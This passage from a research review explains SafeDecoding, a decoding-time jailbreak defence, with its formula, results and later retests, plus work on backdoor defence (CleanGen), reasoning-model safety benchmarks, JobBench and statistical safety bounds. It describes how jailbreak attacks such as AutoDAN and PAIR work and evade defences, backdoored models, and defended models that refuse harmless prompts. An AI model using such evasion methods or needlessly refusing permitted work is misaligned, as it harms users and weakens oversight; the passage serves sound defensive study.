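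The defence uses a second model to find out which tokens to make more likely. The team collected 36 harmful requests in 18 categories, had the original model answer each one twice, and used GPT-4 to keep only the clear refusals. They fine-tuned a copy of the model, which they call the expert model, on these examples. There were at most 72, and the training took less than a minute. The refusals come from the model itself because training on other people's text would change which words the copy tends to use, and the next step depends on both models giving high probability to the same tokens.

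When a user sends a message, both models read it. The program goes down their two ranked lists of tokens until the lists have at least five tokens in common, and it considers only those. It gives each token *x* the score

*P*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) + *α* · (*p*′(*x*) − *p*(*x*))

where *p* is the original model's probability and *p*′ is the expert's. It then rescales the scores to add up to 1. With *α* = 0 the result is the original model, and with *α* = 1 it is the expert. Xu and colleagues use *α* = 3, which goes well past the expert.

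Some invented numbers show the effect on the first token of a reply to a jailbreak:

| Token | Original model | Expert model | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| I | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Sorry | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| As | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Here | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

For "Sure", the sum is 0.55 + 3 × (0.38 − 0.55) = 0.04. With greedy decoding, either model alone would begin with "Sure", but the combination begins with "I". The expert only has to make refusal somewhat more likely than the other model does, because the formula triples the difference. If the expert gives "Sure" a much lower probability, the score for that word falls below zero, and greedy decoding does not choose it. On a harmless request the two models should give similar probabilities, so the formula changes little.

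SafeDecoding applies the formula only to the first two tokens, then decodes normally. Earlier jailbreak research had found that a model that starts by agreeing to a request usually goes on to fulfil it, and Xu and colleagues rely on the same tendency so that a model that starts by refusing continues to refuse. Using the formula throughout would also slow the model down and could make it too cautious.

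### The 2024 results

The team tested the defence on five open models against six published attacks. They measured the attack success rate by searching each response for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", and counted any response without one as a successful attack. They also had GPT-4 rate the harm in each response from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme).

The table gives attack success rates on Vicuna for four of the attacks. GCG and AutoDAN search automatically for text that defeats a model, PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request, and DeepInception is a ready-made template. The last row gives the score on MT-Bench, which tests how well a model follows ordinary instructions.

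| | No defence | Expert model alone | SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% | 8% | 4% |
| AutoDAN | 88% | 8% | 0% |
| PAIR | 88% | 18% | 4% |
| DeepInception | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 6.70 | 3.46 | 6.63 |

The expert alone blocks most attacks, but it also refuses harmless requests, which roughly halves its MT-Bench score. Combining the two models avoids nearly all of that loss. SafeDecoding added 7% to the time per token on Vicuna and 3% on Llama 2, which already refused most of the attacks. Llama 2 lost slightly more helpfulness than Vicuna, with its MT-Bench score falling from 6.38 to 6.07.

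SafeDecoding did much worse on Dolphin, an "uncensored" model. DeepInception succeeded every time with or without the defence, and PAIR still succeeded 64% of the time, down from 82%. This makes sense, since a model with little tendency to refuse gives the formula little to amplify. But these results do not fit the paper's statement that SafeDecoding significantly weakens the attacks "in all models".

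Xu and colleagues also report that the model first refused and then complied in 31 of 250 responses. They call such cases rare, but 12% is not very rare. Their main measure is also likely to miss them, because a response that apologises before complying still contains a refusal phrase. This seems to have happened with Guanaco, another of the five models, where the success rate of DeepInception fell from 100% to 2% but the average harm rating fell only from 4.34 to 2.54. The Vicuna results look sounder, with harm ratings between 1.08 and 1.22 for the four attacks in the table.

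All six attacks are older than the defence, so none was designed to get around it. Xu and colleagues expect that someone will try, and propose choosing *α* and the number of altered tokens at random. In his thesis, Niu also uses randomness against an attacker who knows the policy, and he calculates the best probabilities, which Xu and colleagues have not yet done for their proposal. They also don't establish whether the method would work on models that handle images and sound.

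Niu worked on the attacking side as well, as a co-author of the jailbreak paper *ArtPrompt* (2024).

He also co-authored *CleanGen* (2024), a defense against backdoors that doesn't require the user to know what triggers them. A backdoored model gives the attacker's chosen text a much higher probability than other models do. As the model writes, CleanGen compares its token probabilities with those of a second model that the same attacker has not tampered with. Where the first model's probability is suspiciously high, CleanGen substitutes a token from the second.

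### Newer models and attacks

Two teams retested SafeDecoding in 2026 on newer models and with a wider range of attacks. The table shows average attack success rates. The attacks and judges differ between teams, so only rates in the same row can be fairly compared.

| Test | Model | Attacks | No defence | SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | 6 | 83% | 4% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 69% | 67% |
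| Zhao and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 7 | 88% | 81% |
| Mia and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 9 | 34% | 18% |

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, found that SafeDecoding had almost no benefit on Qwen2.5. The AutoDAN attack succeeded 81% of the time against the defended Qwen2.5, though it never succeeded against the defended Vicuna. Against one of the other attacks, SafeDecoding reduced the share of safe responses from 93.8% to 67.5%. General answer quality stayed within 1% of the original on both models.

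These researchers were promoting their own defence, SafeProbing, which blocked 95% of attacks on Qwen2.5. They also had to train the expert models themselves, though they used SafeDecoding's published scripts and default settings. Competitors may put less effort into tuning a method than its inventors would, but a defence that works only when its inventors tune it is of little use to others.

The formula may explain the weak results. If the expert doesn't recognise a disguised request as harmful, its probabilities will be close to the original model's, and multiplying the small difference by three changes little. The expert was trained on a few dozen plainly worded requests, while several of the newer attacks hide the request inside another task. SafeProbing also checks points throughout the response, so it may catch harmful text that appears after an innocent opening.

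Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *SoK*, a survey with its own experiments. On Llama-3.1-8B, SafeDecoding roughly halved the average attack success rate. It cut AutoDAN's success rate from 76% to 28%, but DeepInception's rose from 42% to 44%. Eleven of the 16 defences they tested had a lower average than SafeDecoding, though two of those eleven refused all 250 harmless prompts in a separate test.

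SafeDecoding's side effects depended on the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, refusals of harmless prompts fell slightly, from 8.0% to 6.4%. On Qwen3.5-4B, they rose from 2.4% to 15.6%, and a combined score for the usefulness of answers fell from 76% to 57%. Qwen3.5-4B is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The defence cut the average length of this reasoning from 1,020 tokens to 11, most likely because it alters the first two tokens, where the reasoning would normally start. The team had no reason to look for this in 2024, because none of their five models was a reasoning model.

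SafeDecoding remains influential, though its results have held up less well. *TrajGuard* (2026) treats it as the leading example of defences that use a safety-trained model to reweight tokens, and proposes an alternative that works without one.

### Measuring safety

Two papers from 2025 measure how safe existing models are. Both list Niu at the University of Washington, alongside Jiang, Xu and Poovendran, so he is almost certainly the same person.

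Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeChain*, studied 12 reasoning models. To find an automatic judge that could handle long responses, they first labelled 360 responses by hand and compared four judges with the labels. Llama-Guard, a model trained to detect unsafe content, matched the human labels 88.2% of the time. Searching for refusal phrases, the method behind SafeDecoding's attack success rates, matched them 70.2% of the time. Both figures are probably too high, because the team had dropped the 88 responses that people found hard to classify.

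They then gave the models 310 direct requests that break usage policies and 250 jailbreak prompts. QwQ, a model from the Chinese developer Qwen, responded safely to 97.1% of the direct requests but only 64.0% of the jailbreaks. No model responded safely to more than 67.2% of the jailbreaks.

Testing only one response per request can also make a model look safer than it is, since an attacker can ask again. On a smaller set of direct requests, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 gave safe responses 60.0% of the time, but all five of its responses to the same request were safe for only 33.3% of the requests.

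Jiang and colleagues also judged the reasoning and the answer separately. On the direct requests, 22.4% of responses from the DeepSeek family combined unsafe reasoning with a safe answer, which matters if users can read the reasoning. Forcing a model to skip its reasoning made its answers safer but removed the ability that makes such models useful. To improve safety while keeping the reasoning, the team built a set of training examples with safe reasoning. Two models fine-tuned on it became safer and kept their performance on six mathematics and coding benchmarks.

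Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *SoSBench* to test language models on harmful requests that take scientific knowledge to understand. It has 3,000 prompts, 500 each in chemistry, biology, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. The team took hazardous terms from laws and official standards, added technical synonyms, and used a language model to write varied requests around them. They tested 26 models. DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful responses to 84.9% of the prompts and GPT-4.1 to 50.3%.

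The full DeepSeek-R1 responded unsafely to only about 15% of the direct requests in *SafeChain*, compared with 84.9% of the prompts in *SoSBench*, so how safe it looks depends heavily on the questions. Part of the gap arises because the team tested candidate prompts for *SoSBench* on three small models and removed those that drew no harmful response. This makes the test demanding, so the 84.9% doesn't estimate how often DeepSeek-R1 would help with dangerous science in general. The figure also counts responses that break policy, whether or not the information in them would work.

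### Measuring usefulness

*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measures how well AI agents do office work that people would like to hand over. Niu is one of 24 authors, near the end of the list. The team started from a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated which of their duties they wanted AI to take on, and built 130 tasks in 35 occupations, split evenly between a main set and an easier one. A reporter's task, for example, involves checking water-quality records from several years against official guidance. The agent gets a folder of files, some of which may conflict, and has to produce finished documents.

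The scoring is strict. Each task has an average of 35.6 yes-or-no criteria, grouped into chains that follow the steps of an argument. A chain *r* earns its weight *w*ᵣ only if the work meets every criterion in it, so the score for a task is

*s* = Σ *w*ᵣ*z*ᵣ / Σ *w*ᵣ

where *z*ᵣ is 1 for a complete chain and 0 for any other. A correct figure reached by a wrong method earns nothing if the method is part of the chain.

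Claude Opus 4.7, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, had the best result in May 2026, with 45.9% on the main set. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scored 42.7%, and no model from another developer passed 19%. The abstract refers to 36 models, but the results table lists 36 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. The software affects the score, as GPT-5.4 scored 38.9% in Codex and 33.1% in OpenClaw. Because the chains are all-or-nothing, an agent that scored 45.9% could still have gotten at least half of the details right.

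JobBench measures whether an agent can do the work, not whether it would refuse a harmful task. Safety scores do not show whether a model is still useful; the two defences that refused every harmless prompt, for example, were not. Xu and colleagues needed both kinds of test to show that SafeDecoding was better than using the expert alone.

### What a proof could add

In *C-SafeGen* (2026), Kang, Chen and Bo Li, a co-author of Niu's, object that defences like SafeDecoding come with no formal guarantee, and they propose a statistical one. A guard model scores the risk of a system's responses to a sample of prompts, and a formula turns the average score into an upper limit on the true average risk.

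One of their bounds can be applied to SafeDecoding, where AutoDAN failed on Vicuna in all 50 attempts. With no successes in *N* attempts, the upper limit on the success rate at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*), or about 5.8% for *N* = 50. So even if the judge made no mistakes, the reported rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of about one success in 17 attempts.

This limit holds only for further prompts of the same kind, and an attacker can switch to another kind. The guarantees in Niu's thesis are stronger in this respect because they cover everything the adversary could do within the model, including attacks nobody has tried. But they require a list of the system's states, each side's possible actions and the probabilities of what follows, which nobody has for conversations with a chatbot.

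Experiments don't require a mathematical model, and they can reveal effects that nobody would have thought to include in one, such as the disappearance of Qwen3.5-4B's reasoning. Algebra can prove that SafeDecoding changes nothing when its two language models agree completely, but only testing can show how often a disguised request makes them agree.
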